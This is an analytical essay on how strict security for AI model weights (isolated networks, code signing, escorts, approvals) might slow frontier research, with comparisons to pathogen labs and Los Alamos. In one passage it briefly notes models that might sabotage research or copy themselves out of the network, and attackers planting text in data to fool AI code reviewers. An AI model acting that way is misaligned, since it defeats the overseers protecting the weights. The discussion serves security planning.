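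AI coding assistants make these reviews more important. Intelligence Community News points out that an assistant chooses packages from an old snapshot of what is available and can't tell a real package from a malicious one published last week under a similar name. Developers who typed the names themselves had a chance to notice. But a researcher who needs only one function from a library can now ask a model inside the network to write it instead of importing the library.

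### Working without the internet

On the isolated network in Thiergart and colleagues' SL5 draft, researchers can't download software, search the web or use another company's AI tools. The draft also bans wireless devices, cameras, microphones and video conferencing from the rooms where people use the network. Two researchers in different cities could message each other over the encrypted link between their offices, but couldn't hold a video call while looking at the same results.

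The building may also contain ordinary rooms with no connection to the protected network, where researchers could use the internet. Each trip would include passing through a mantrap, a small space between two locked doors that lets the company check who is entering. Someone who made ten six-minute trips a day would lose an hour, or about an eighth of the working day.

A company could avoid many of these trips by copying manuals and approved software into the network in advance. A good AI model inside the network could also answer most of the questions people used to type into a search engine. Its answers wouldn't cover a bug reported last week unless the company kept bringing in new information.

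Losing outside AI tools should be a smaller problem for a frontier company than for most organisations. According to Intelligence Community News, classified networks are adopting open-weight models because they can't connect to hosted ones. A company such as Anthropic or OpenAI would already have its own best model inside the isolated network.

Researchers couldn't work from home, because every computer with access to the network would have to be in a secure room. If a training job crashed at nine in the evening, nobody could restart it from home, and the chips might sit idle for 12 hours. The company could pay for a night shift or let an AI agent restart simple jobs. *Things I’d suggest to an AI lab CISO*, a forum post addressed to the head of security at an AI company, suggests trying a new office for employees who like to work from home. The draft allows secure offices in other cities,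 but each one would need the same expensive construction.

Entry to these rooms could be a bigger problem. Thiergart and colleagues require two authorised people to be present at all times. They also require anyone without the highest clearance, including people with the second-highest, to be accompanied continuously by someone who has it. If one escort could watch five people, a company with 500 researchers below the top level would need 100 escorts whenever they were all at work.

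The company could give all 500 the highest clearance instead, but the draft reserves that level for the custodians of the weights. Vetting for that level includes interviews with the employee and their references, and the company has to repeat it every 13 months. The rule may be a flaw in an early draft, but if the final standard keeps it, it could slow research more than code signing does.

### Calculating the loss

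Suppose a research cycle normally takes *T* days, and a share *q* of cycles has to wait an extra *d* days for approval. The average cycle then takes *T* + *qd* days. A researcher who needs the result of each cycle before starting the next will complete this fraction of the usual number:

*T* / (*T* + *qd*)

The examples below are illustrations, not measurements. Only the 24-hour wait comes from RAND.

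| Example | Normal cycle | Share that waits | Wait | Fewer cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occasional security review | 3 days | 20% | 2 days | 12% |
| Frequent security review | 3 days | 50% | 3 days | 33% |
| A change to the weight interface in one experiment out of ten | 3 days | 10% | 1 day | 3% |
| A signature for every fix while debugging | 2 hours | 100% | 8 hours | 80% |

The 80% loss applies only while the researcher is debugging. If debugging normally takes a fifth of a project and becomes five times slower, and the rest is unchanged, the whole project takes 1.8 times as long. The researcher then completes about 44% fewer projects in the same time.

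The same wait takes up a larger share of each cycle when the rest of the work is faster. With occasional security review, as in the first row, the average wait is 0.4 days per cycle. If AI tools cut the normal cycle from three days to one, the loss rises from 12% to 29%. Even if the rest of the cycle took no time, the researcher could complete only 2.5 cycles a day (1 divided by 0.4). A company that speeds up its researchers with AI has to speed up its approvals too, or it will lose much of the benefit.

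### Shortening the wait

The formula assumes that the researcher does nothing useful while waiting, but people usually have more than one experiment to run. Suppose each three-day cycle needs only one day of the researcher's attention, and the rest is computer time. The researcher can complete one cycle a day by keeping three experiments going at once. With an average wait of 0.4 days per cycle, the researcher would need to keep about 3.4 going to maintain that rate.

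This works only if the experiments don't depend on each other and the company has enough chips. Each line of research still takes about 13% longer to produce results, which matters when one result determines what to try next.

Researchers can also batch their requests. If five experiments share one two-day review, the delay averages out to 0.4 days per experiment. But a fault in one may delay the other four, and the first result might have shown that the rest weren't worth running.

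Approving types of experiment would probably help more. A security team could review a training program once, then let researchers change the examples and a fixed list of settings without asking again. If this reduced the share of experiments that wait three days from 50% to 10%, the loss would fall from 33% to about 9%. The team would need to choose the settings carefully, since some, such as the loss function, can leak the weights. Researchers with unusual ideas would still have to wait, and within a year staff might stop proposing experiments that don't fit an approved type.

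Automated review shortens the wait for approval. A program can check in minutes whether a change touches the weight interface or imports new software, and send only the unclear cases to a person.

*Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO* says that security projects hurt productivity much more if a company waits until they are urgent, because engineers then have to use whatever the security team can put together quickly. This seems right, and it's a problem for plans to turn on SL5 only when the danger is close. A company that wants to do that should at least have its researchers test the tools beforehand.

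### Queues and false alarms

A review that takes an hour can easily cause a wait of a day. In the standard mathematical model of a queue, requests arrive at random and one person deals with them. If that person is busy a fraction *u* of the time, the average wait before they start on a new request is *u*/(1 − *u*) times the length of a review. For one-hour reviews, this gives:

| Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average wait in working hours |
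|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 80% | 4 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 95% | 19 |

When the reviewer is already busy 90% of the time, a 6% increase in requests more than doubles the wait. Several reviewers who share one queue can absorb the increase with less delay, but they also need some spare time. That spare time keeps researchers' waits short, though a manager who saw a reviewer idle for half the day might want to cut the job.

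RAND's SL3 benchmark calls for a security team of at least two dozen people or 5% of the company's staff, whichever is larger. At 5%, there is one security specialist for every 19 other employees. If ten of those 19 are researchers, and each makes one request a day that takes half an hour to review, the specialist will spend five hours a day on reviews, on top of defending networks. If AI tools doubled the number of requests, reviews would take ten hours a day and the queue would keep growing. So a company that follows RAND's staffing figures can't have people review everything its researchers do.

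False alarms add to the queue. At SL4, RAND wants an alert whenever someone interacts with the protected system in a way the security team hasn't already seen and understood. This suits a system that serves customers, because most requests look alike. Researchers often do new things, so they would set off many alerts, and someone would have to investigate each one. The alerts should become rarer as the team learns what normal research looks like, but a new training method would set off more.

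Waiting also breaks a researcher's concentration. Someone who switches to another project for six hours may need half an hour to remember what they were doing. Losing that half hour hardly matters if it happens once a week, but it would be a serious loss if it happened several times a day.

### Evidence from software companies

Ordinary software companies have long argued about whether formal approvals slow them down. The evidence includes *DORA's Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* (2019), a survey of almost 1,000 people by a research group at Google Cloud. It sorted respondents into four groups by how quickly and reliably their organisations release software. A finished change typically reached users in less than a day in the best group, compared with one to six months in the worst.

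Respondents whose organisations required an outside board or a senior manager to approve significant changes were 2.6 times more likely to be in the worst group. DORA found no evidence that these approvals were associated with fewer failed changes. Its data supported the idea that extra approvals make organisations release larger batches less often, and that these larger batches fail more often. Respondents who clearly understood their approval process were 1.8 times more likely to be in the best group, so part of the delay may come from not knowing whom to ask.

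DORA's guide *Streamlining change approval* recommends review by a teammate, automated tests, and extra scrutiny only for risky changes. It warns that people far from the work may not understand what a change will do. RAND's two-person rule therefore resembles the teammate review that DORA recommends, while a separate review by security staff is closer to the kind of approval that was associated with slow delivery.

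The survey can't show that approvals caused the delays. Poor performance could have led to the approvals instead, since DORA says organisations often add them after failed releases. Company size also complicates the comparison, because companies with more than 5,000 employees performed worse and DORA thinks heavy approval processes are only part of the reason. The respondents came through mailing lists, social media and personal contacts, so most probably knew DORA's ideas already. The worst-performing group was only 12% of the sample, or roughly 120 people. The link between approvals and performance was significant at the 5% level, a weaker standard than the 0.1% that most links in DORA's model met.

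The 2.6 also cannot go into the formula above, because DORA reports how likely an organisation is to belong to a group, not how many days an approval adds. DORA defines a failed change as one that causes something like an outage, and a security review might stop someone from stealing weights even if it does nothing to prevent outages.

DORA found no evidence that a company's industry affected its performance, except that retail did slightly better. Organisations in finance and government could still be fast, even though they often require someone other than the author to approve a change. This is mildly encouraging for weight security, although few of them work on an isolated network.

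The survey also found that people who used external search, such as search engines and the programming forum Stack Overflow, were 1.67 times more likely to say they felt productive. For searching the company's own documents and code, the figure was 1.73. A good internal search system might therefore make up for some of what people lose without internet access, but people who feel productive may just be better at looking things up. The survey also predates AI assistants that could answer most programming questions.

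In-house software may be a poor substitute for popular tools. In DORA's survey, 20% of respondents in the worst-performing group relied mainly on in-house tools for releasing software, compared with 5–6% in the other groups. DORA blames the cost of maintaining them. A frontier company in 2026 could have AI do much of that maintenance, so the disadvantage is probably smaller now.

DORA's results give less support to the worry about switching between projects. DORA expected the best and worst groups to differ in how many projects and roles people handled at once, but found no significant difference. This is weak evidence about researchers who have to switch because they are waiting for approval.

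*Puppet and CircleCI's 2020 State of DevOps Report* (2020) is consistent with DORA's findings on approvals. Companies with the most developed DevOps practices, meaning close cooperation between the people who write software and those who run it, were nearly three times as likely to manage changes very effectively. The companies that managed changes most effectively automated more of their testing and relied much less on manual approval. Both sponsors sell automation tools, so they had a reason to welcome this result.

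Taken together, the surveys are decent evidence that the type of approval matters, and weak evidence about how much time any approval costs.

### When AI agents do the research

Approvals slow AI agents far more than people, because agents work so quickly. If an agent can complete a cycle in 20 minutes but has to wait four hours for a person each time, it loses 92% of its speed. Even rare approvals are expensive:

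| Share of cycles that wait four hours | Loss for an agent with 20-minute cycles | Loss for a person with three-day cycles |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 38% | 0.3% |
| 100% | 92% | 5% |

Approval may also take longer than four hours outside office hours. An agent that asks at six in the evening may wait until nine the next morning, which is enough time for 45 cycles.

The company could run more agents to make up for the wait. Each cycle would take 260 minutes instead of 20, so 13 agents could complete as many cycles as one agent that never waited. But each agent's work would still progress at a thirteenth of the speed, and somebody would have to review three requests an hour, day and night.

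Thiergart and colleagues avoid most of this by letting agents run their experiments outside the enclave, in the larger isolated network, without waiting for a person's approval. Agents also lose less than people do from isolation, because they have no use for video calls or a home office.

This arrangement works for experiments on smaller or less dangerous models. To retrain the protected model, an agent has to run its code in the enclave, and someone has to test and sign that code first. As the 5% row shows, an agent that needed the enclave for only one experiment in 20 would lose more than a third of its speed if each signature took four hours. Companies could reduce the loss by having agents try their ideas on small models and send only the best ideas to the enclave.

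With fewer approvals, people also see less of what the agents do. Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out of the network as a kind of insider threat. Their first draft has no measures designed specifically for this threat, but they expect later versions to include some. If those versions required a person to approve more of the agents' experiments, the agents would lose much of their speed.

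A company could have another AI model check the experiments instead, which might take seconds, but the company would then have to trust that model not to miss an attack or help with one. Thiergart and colleagues expect attackers to fool AI code reviewers by planting text in outside data, so the data screening would have to protect the reviewer as well as the agents.

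## How far slower experiments mean slower progress

If security makes researchers get 30% less done, their company's progress will probably slow by less than 30%. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so they would have spent some of the time security takes from them waiting for chips anyway. And when an approval holds up one experiment, they can work on another and drop the experiments that matter least.

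Suppose a team plans ten experiments for the month, and the best is worth ten points, the next nine, and so on down to one. If the team has time for only seven and knows which three are worst, it can drop those and lose 6 points out of 55, or 11%. A team that dropped three at random would lose 30% on average, and real teams presumably fall in between.

### A simple formula

Economists often treat research as something a company produces from labour and computing power. In one of the simplest versions, progress is proportional to:

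C^(1 − a) × L^a

Here *C* is the computing power available for experiments, and *L* is labour, the useful work of researchers and their AI agents. The number *a*, between 0 and 1, sets how much labour matters. Halving labour while computing power stays the same reduces progress by 29% at *a* = 0.5 and by 19% at *a* = 0.3.

| Labour lost | Progress lost if *a* = 0.3 | Progress lost if *a* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
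| 10% | 3% | 5% |
| 30% | 10% | 16% |
| 50% | 19% | 29% |

This affects whether security is worth the slowdown. For a company with a six-month lead, the break-even slowdown was between 2.5% and 17.5%. A 30% slowdown is far above that range, but 16% is just inside it.

The formula gives these results only if the chips stay as busy as before. If chips sit idle while their job waits for a signature, the company loses computing power as well as labour. If both fell by 30%, progress would also fall by 30%, whatever the value of *a*. So a company should let other jobs use the chips while a job waits.

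Some security measures also use computing power directly. In Asad and Grunseid's tests, encryption made one training job take 13% longer. If every experiment took that much longer and *a* were 0.3, progress would slow by about 8%, almost as much as from losing 30% of the labour.

### Whether chips can replace researchers

The formula assumes that a company can partly make up for missing researchers with more chips. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily it can do this, and the formula sets it to 1. Chips replace researchers more easily when the elasticity is above 1, and at 0, extra chips can't make up for missing researchers at all.

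Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, using 27 yearly observations from 2014 to 2024. Over that period, chips became much cheaper relative to wages. If companies responded by using far more computing power per employee, that would suggest chips can replace people.

The estimated elasticity depended on how computing power was measured. Using total computing power, it was 2.58. But useful experiments may need more computing power as models grow, so a second estimate used the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its largest models. That estimate was −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from 0.

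If labour and computing power start out equally important, the estimates imply:

| Elasticity | Labour falls 30% | Labour halves | Labour doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 16% less progress | 27% less | 47% more |
| 1 (the simple formula) | 16% less progress | 29% less | 41% more |
| 0 | 30% less progress | 50% less | No change |

How much security slows progress depends little on whether the elasticity is 1 or 2.58, but a lot on whether it is close to 0. People usually cite a low elasticity as a reason that extra AI labour won't speed up research much, because a shortage of chips will hold it back. But a low elasticity also means that a company can't use chips to replace the labour it loses to security. The exception is a company that already has more researchers than its chips can keep busy. If it has 20% more than that, it could lose 30% of its labour and only 16% of its progress.

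Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu didn't know how much computing power each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same for every company in every year, and they admit that the estimate based on those experiments "could be badly wrong" as a result. The other estimate, 2.58, fell to 1.49 when they used only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when they calculated the price of computing power differently.

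Other modellers have assumed a value. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) used an elasticity of 1 between scientists and computing power. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes an elasticity below 1 between different research tasks, so a slow task holds back the others. If that is right, security that slowed only one kind of work, such as running code on the weights, would also make the rest of the research less productive.

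### Three imaginary companies

In 2025, Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, approached the question with a thought experiment. They imagined three AI companies with the same total computing power but very different amounts of labour:

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
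| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Quality of staff | Nobody above today's median | Like a frontier company | All world-class |
| Total computing power | 10 million H100-years | 10 million H100-years | 10 million H100-years |

Ryan Greenblatt, the main author, guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieved. He argues that if losing that much labour is so damaging, gaining a similar amount should be very helpful. The best guess is that AutomatedCorp, a hypothetical company whose AI researchers work 50 times as fast as people, would make progress about 20 times as fast as NormalCorp.

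The SlowCorp guess implies a value for *a*. SlowCorp has about 50 times less time and five times fewer people. Greenblatt suggests that the smaller staff reduces useful labour only about threefold, because people get in each other's way, so SlowCorp has roughly 150 times less labour in total. If it makes a tenth as much progress, *a* is about 0.46, and a 30% loss of labour would reduce progress by 15%, close to the 16% from the simple formula. However, this estimate relies on one person's intuition about an extreme case.

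One commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D* objected that SlowCorp would have 625,000 chips per researcher and would not know how to use them. A company that had always been short of labour would have automated more of its work and would do much better. By the same reasoning, security should slow research less if a company introduces it gradually and has time to rearrange its work.

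Other commenters thought that progress depends on the number of experiments close to the size of the largest models. One quoted the AI researcher Sholto Douglas as saying in an interview that changes that help a small model can hurt a larger one. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example of a method that makes small training runs 1.1 times as efficient and very large ones four times as efficient. Davidson doesn't expect this dependence on scale to slow AI progress much overall. But it could be a serious problem under strict weight security, because researchers who tested ideas on small models to avoid the weight enclave's rules might discard such a method.

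Company budgets suggest a lower value of *a*. According to the formula, a company that divides its research budget sensibly will spend a share *a* of it on labour. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Suppose, for illustration, that a quarter of this went to experiments and that the company had 4,000 researchers who cost $1 million a year each. Labour would then be $1 billion of a $3.5 billion quarterly research budget, and *a* would be about 0.29. This is probably too low. As Greenblatt and Lifland point out, companies can't really pay more to get faster or much better employees, which means labour may be worth much more to them than it costs.

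### Better algorithms and scarce chips

In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. He can see figures that outsiders have to estimate. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and public estimates had typically been too high.

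If better algorithms are the main source of progress, a company that slows its research will see its models improve more slowly, and it can't easily make up for this with a bigger training run. But Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. That suggests a low value of *a*, so a company with plenty of chips could lose a lot of labour without slowing much.

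Suppose better algorithms account for 90% of the improvement in a company's models. A 30% loss of labour would then slow the overall improvement by about 15% if *a* is 0.5 and 9% if it is 0.3. If algorithms account for only 60%, the slowdown would be about 10% and 6% respectively. Kaplan's statement is a reason to use the higher share but also the lower value of *a*.

*My picture of the present in AI* puts the share at perhaps 60% or 80%. It also estimates that when AI made engineers 1.6 times as fast, overall progress became only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, partly because research also requires other labour. If the same relationship held for slowdowns, a 30% loss of engineering speed would slow overall progress by about 10–13%.

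### When AI supplies most of the labour

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct study of how labour affects progress at a frontier company. METR, which evaluates AI models, concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the uncertainty range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

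Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress. If *a* is 0.5, the labour needed grows with the square of that speed-up, to four to nine times as much. Because new ideas also get harder to find, Cotra roughly guesses that AI has multiplied Anthropic's research labour by about ten. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a figure of about 12.

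If Cotra is right, limits on using the newest model could slow research much more than approvals do. If the limits meant that AI multiplied labour by five instead of ten, labour would halve and progress would fall by 29%. Without any help from AI, progress would fall by 68%. A company can avoid most of this slowdown by running its best model inside the isolated network.

METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that AI's share is less than half, because when AI makes researchers faster, a company has a strong incentive to give them more chips too. Tadepalli uses a model by Greenblatt in which *a* is 0.55. At that value, a 30% loss of labour would reduce progress by 18%.

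Tadepalli's argument also works in reverse. When security slows its researchers, a company gets less out of its research chips and may prefer to use some of them to serve customers. If it cut computing power for research in proportion to labour, a 30% loss of labour would slow research by 30%. A company in a close race probably wouldn't cut that much, but it would be tempted to cut some computing power.

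### Losses that the formula leaves out

The formula treats labour as a single total, as if every useful finding reached everyone who could use it. Suppose each of ten teams finds a way to make training 2% more efficient. Together, the ten improvements make training 22% more efficient. If compartmentalisation keeps half of them from the people who train the model, the gain is only 10%, even though the company has as many researchers and chips as before. Teams that don't talk to each other may also repeat each other's failed experiments. A company that protects only its weights can avoid most of these losses.

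Isolation could also make researchers worse at choosing experiments. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview, Lifland separates coding from "research taste", the skill of picking the right experiments and interpreting the results. In his model, even unlimited coding labour would make research only about 15 times faster, because computing power would hold it back. Research taste has a more direct effect, since someone with five times better taste gets five times as much value from the same chips. If researchers' choices became 10% worse because they saw less data and heard fewer ideas, the company would get 10% less value from its chips.

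The best researchers can most easily leave for an employer with fewer rules. Suppose 20 people do a quarter of a company's useful research and half of them leave. Labour falls by 12.5%, and at *a* = 0.5 progress falls by about 6%. If they all join a competitor of the same size, the competitor's progress rises by about 6%, which leaves the company about 12% slower than the competitor. Nobody seems to have published a count of how many AI researchers have left a company because of its security, so the effect could be large or almost zero.

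Delays become more serious if AI speeds up its own development. In Lifland's model, a tenfold gain in software efficiency makes more research effort possible, but the next tenfold gain also requires more effort. If the increase in available effort is larger than the increase required, progress keeps accelerating even without more chips.

If AI speeds up AI research, a short delay can leave a company far behind. Suppose AI doubles the speed of research every six months, and one company is three months behind another. After two years it is still three months behind, but that gap now equals more than three years of progress at the original speed. If security keeps slowing the company by 16%, it also gets each better research AI later. If all the acceleration comes from its own AI, a milestone that was two years away will take almost five months longer to reach.

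Cotra notes that a naive extrapolation of Anthropic's acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year. If that happened, a few months could easily determine which company reached it first.

### Why the loss could be smaller

If research grows mainly because companies buy more chips and hire more people, the delay from security measures eventually stops growing. In Lifland's model, software efficiency depends on all the research a company has done so far. If research effort doubles every year, a company whose security measures cut its research by 16% needs at most about three extra months to reach the same total, however long the measures last. If effort stayed constant, the company would fall almost two months further behind every year.

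Research effort could plausibly grow that fast. According to You's estimates, Anthropic's spending on computing power is growing about fourfold a year. If computing power for research grew at the same rate, labour stayed constant and *a* were 0.5, research effort would double every year. A company with a six-month lead could then keep about half of it, even if its competitors had much weaker security.

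Automation could also make restricted access less of a burden, because a company that uses AI for most of its research can manage with far fewer people and loses less by locking out most of its staff. Dean forecasts that the number of employees with privileged access to a leading American company's latest algorithmic secrets will fall from about 2,000 in 2026 to 200 during 2027, and to around 100 by the end of that year. These figures are for secrets, but the same change would make it easier to restrict access to the weights.

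RAND's limit of 100 people who may run their own code on the weights would severely restrict a company with 1,000 researchers who all need to do so. It would barely affect a company where 100 people supervised AI agents that did the rest of the work.

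## What other secured research fields show

Biologists who study dangerous germs and physicists who design nuclear weapons have worked under strict security for decades, and a few people have tried to measure how much this has hindered their work. The closest case to weight security is American research on anthrax and Ebola. Congress imposed much tighter rules on this research after anthrax letters killed five people in the US in 2001.

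### Anthrax and Ebola research after 2001

The US government regulates a list of "select agents", germs and toxins that pose a severe threat to people, animals or crops. *Pathogen Security-Help or Hindrance?* (Morse, 2015) describes how the rules grew. From 1997, a laboratory had to register only if it shipped or received a select agent. Laws from 2001 and 2002 extended registration to every laboratory that had one, and required the government to vet each person with access. They also barred some people, including most citizens of countries that the US considers sponsors of terrorism. Like weight security, the rules limit who has access and track every copy.

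In 2010, Dias, Casman and colleagues published a study of the effects in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They counted papers on anthrax and Ebola before and after 2002, left out those the laws wouldn't affect, such as review articles, and compared the totals with research funding. As a control, they looked at *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that isn't on the list. CIDRAP's *News Scan* (2010), from an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, gives the main figures:

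| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 82% |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 57% |
| *Klebsiella* (not regulated) | 26 | 17 | 35% |

The authors concluded that select-agent research had become perhaps two to five times less efficient, which roughly matches the raw figures. But the cost of a *Klebsiella* paper also rose, to about 1.5 times its earlier level, which these laws can't explain. After adjusting for this general rise, an anthrax paper cost about 3.7 times as much as before and an Ebola paper about 1.5 times as much.

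Even these adjusted figures probably overstate the effect of security. The authors acknowledged that they couldn't match funding to particular papers. Funding for select agents also rose steeply after 2001, and a sudden increase in funding usually produces less research per dollar. For example, if funding rose tenfold and the number of papers grew with its square root, papers per dollar would fall by 68% even without new rules. *Klebsiella* is a poor control for this effect unless its funding rose steeply too.

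Morse objects that the study ignored changes in the kind of research and the rising cost of laboratory animals and of animal experiments in high-security laboratories. Morse also objects that universities were making researchers pay more of their own salaries from grants, but this objection is weaker because the change presumably affected *Klebsiella* researchers too. Morse co-chaired the committee behind the 1997 rules and so isn't a neutral critic, but the objections are reasonable.

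Some of the lost efficiency also came from spending on security. Brickley reported in *Sweeping controls on select agents* that the rules would cost more than 1,500 institutions between $23,400 and $730,400 each in the first year. In surveys from 2004 and 2005, about 40% of select-agent researchers said they had to pay for security upgrades with research funds. An AI company that paid for security from a separate budget would have the same expense without cutting research to cover it.

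Research on select agents still grew. Scientists published more papers a year than before, more institutions took part, and new researchers entered the field, although many didn't stay. The extra money more than made up for the lost efficiency. The study therefore gives some support both to people who fear a large slowdown and to those who think a rich sponsor can tolerate one.

Anthrax research lost much more efficiency than Ebola research. A plausible reason is that Ebola researchers already worked in the most tightly controlled laboratories, so the new rules changed less for them. By the same reasoning, an AI company that had already restricted access to its weights would lose less by moving to SL4 than one whose researchers kept copies on their laptops.

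### How long the biologists waited

The best evidence of how long experiments took comes from interviews, though they cover only a few people. Papers per dollar don't measure this. Grant reports in *Biosecurity laws hobble research* that some scientists told Casman their work took twice as long because of the paperwork. They had to record exact volumes even when they moved a sample between containers in the same laboratory.

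Lisa Hensley, a virologist at the US Army's infectious-disease institute, told Grant that getting into a laboratory of the highest security level took about a month in 1998. By 2010, getting into a lower-level laboratory, where newcomers trained for the highest level, took six to nine months. Hensley's team had also spent nine months trying to get a virus sample from Germany.

*The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress* (Shurtleff, Garza and colleagues, 2012) gives similar figures. Medical and behavioural screening took one to two months or longer, and the background investigation took three to 24 months. Training followed, including many hours of supervised practice in a pressurised suit. Much of this protects researchers from infection, which isn't a concern for an AI company. But a company that wanted government-style clearances would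 face the same background checks, so these figures lend some support to Thiergart's complaint that clearances take too long.

A wait before starting work matters more if people don't stay long. Hensley's figures imply an extra wait of five to eight months, which is 10–17% of a four-year stay and 21–33% of a two-year stay. The real loss would be smaller, because a new employee can do other work while waiting. At an AI company, though, someone who waited nine months might find that a newer model had replaced the one they joined to study.

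Later work on the pathogen rules hasn't settled how large the effect was. Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues (2018), in *Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis*, interviewed researchers, laboratory staff and companies, and found little if any numerical data on indirect effects such as lost staff or knowledge. The interviews do support the direction of the earlier findings. Delays led some researchers to switch to subjects outside the rules, and some institutions gave up select agents altogether.

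Berger and colleagues also point out that the burden of a review system depends on all the projects it has to check, not only those it ends up regulating. If an AI company's security staff had to read 100 proposals to find the five that touched the weights, the other 95 would have to wait too.

Most of these scientists thought the government should regulate select agents (93.4% in one survey that Morse cites). They complained mainly about costs, bureaucracy, the tedium of counting samples and barriers to working with foreign colleagues, according to a 2006 study that Morse also cites. The government's biosecurity advisory board objected that the rules treated every agent alike, which made research on the less dangerous ones needlessly hard. A 2010 presidential order required officials to identify the most dangerous agents for extra protection, and they chose 13. The SL5 draft similarly limits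 the weight enclave to covered models.

It's hard to say how much these rules improved security. Between 2004 and 2010, laboratories reported no thefts and had one confirmed loss in 3,412 shipments. But nobody kept comparable records before the rules existed, so they could have prevented many thefts or none.

### The Manhattan Project

General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project to build the atomic bomb, is the best-known defender of compartmentalisation. According to the Nuclear Museum, each worker under Groves knew only what they needed to. Leo Szilard, a physicist who worked on the first nuclear chain reaction, complained that this delayed the project by months.

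Szilard had good reason to resent the policy. *Leo Szilard*, a biography from the US Energy Department's OSTI, describes him as a frustrated man on the edge of the project, whom Groves considered troublesome at best and an enemy agent at worst. He is therefore a good witness to how secrecy affects a scientist who is shut out, but a less reliable judge of how much it delayed everyone else.

Groves, by contrast, argued in a memoir that compartmentalisation improved efficiency as well as security, because people concentrated on their own jobs. But he was defending his own policy, and neither man could compare the project with a version that had no compartmentalisation.

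*Groves and the Scientists* (Goldberg, 1995) notes that scientists on the Manhattan Project designed and made the weapons essentially from scratch in less than three years. But Groves let them talk more freely where the design work most depended on it. At Los Alamos, the isolated laboratory in New Mexico where they designed the bomb, Robert Oppenheimer held regular meetings at which scientists from different groups discussed their problems. So the project shows that research can go quickly behind a strict outer barrier, but it is much weaker evidence that it can do so when colleagues aren't allowed to talk.

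The SL5 draft proposes something fairly similar, with researchers working together inside an isolated network. The open discussion at Los Alamos also carried a risk. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist there, gave the Soviet Union details of the bomb's design. In AI, that kind of knowledge would count as algorithmic secrets. The weights are more like the enriched uranium, which took enormous plants to produce and which guards could watch.

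The project's speed is also limited evidence of how fast its research went. Goldberg stresses that the scientists' work was only one of many critical parts. Much of the schedule depended on factories to produce uranium and plutonium, and the government built several kinds of plant at once because nobody knew which would work best. If the scientists had lost a month while the factories were still being built, the bomb might not have arrived any later. Lost research time might likewise matter little to an AI company that is mostly waiting for chips, but it would matter more to one that is waiting for better ideas.

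### The 2004 halt at Los Alamos

Los Alamos still designs nuclear weapons, and the argument over its security has continued. In 2002, the Commission on Science and Security, led by former deputy defence secretary John Hamre, warned that the Energy Department's security policies risked harming both the science and the security of its laboratories. Like RAND's interviews, this was the judgement of experienced people, and it didn't establish how much research time the laboratories were losing.

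Two years later, Los Alamos stopped almost all its work. GAO's *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005), by the office that audits the government for Congress, describes what happened. A laser accident had partly blinded a student, and the laboratory had reported two classified computer disks missing. On 16 July 2004, the director suspended everything except critical activities. Staff sorted the laboratory's 384 activities by risk and restarted them in stages:

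| Risk | Number of activities | When almost all had restarted |
|---|---|---|
| Low, such as unclassified computer work | 341 | Mid-August 2004 |
| Moderate, such as light laboratory work | 25 | November 2004 |
| High, such as work with nuclear materials or classified disks | 18 | February 2005 |

The laboratory estimated the cost at $121 million. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency that oversees it, estimated it at up to $370 million. GAO considered neither figure accurate, because the laboratory hadn't recorded how many hours people spent on the halt.

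Neither the laboratory's method nor the agency's could produce a reliable figure. The laboratory had used a formula based on average labour costs and left out most support costs, such as administration. The agency included support costs but treated a whole unit as idle until its last activity restarted, even if most of its staff had been back at work for months.

These are the costs of a halt, so they don't measure how much security rules slow a laboratory on an ordinary day. During the halt, the government paid people who were reviewing procedures or taking safety training instead of doing research. Measuring the everyday slowdown would require comparing how much the same people achieved under looser and stricter rules while the laboratory was running normally. The laser accident was also as much a reason for the halt as the missing disks were.

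A complete halt of one month loses about as much research time as an 8% slowdown over a year. If better everyday security prevented one such halt a year at a company, it would be worth a slowdown of up to 8% for that reason alone.

Almost all the laboratory's programmes had caught up by the end of September 2005, according to managers there and at the agency. They had changed only one major delivery date for nuclear weapons. But two of the weapons programmes kept to their final dates by leaving less time to analyse test results and to change the design if a test went wrong. This was risky, but the tests went well. An AI company delayed by security might likewise be tempted to catch up by spending less time testing a new model for dangerous behaviour.

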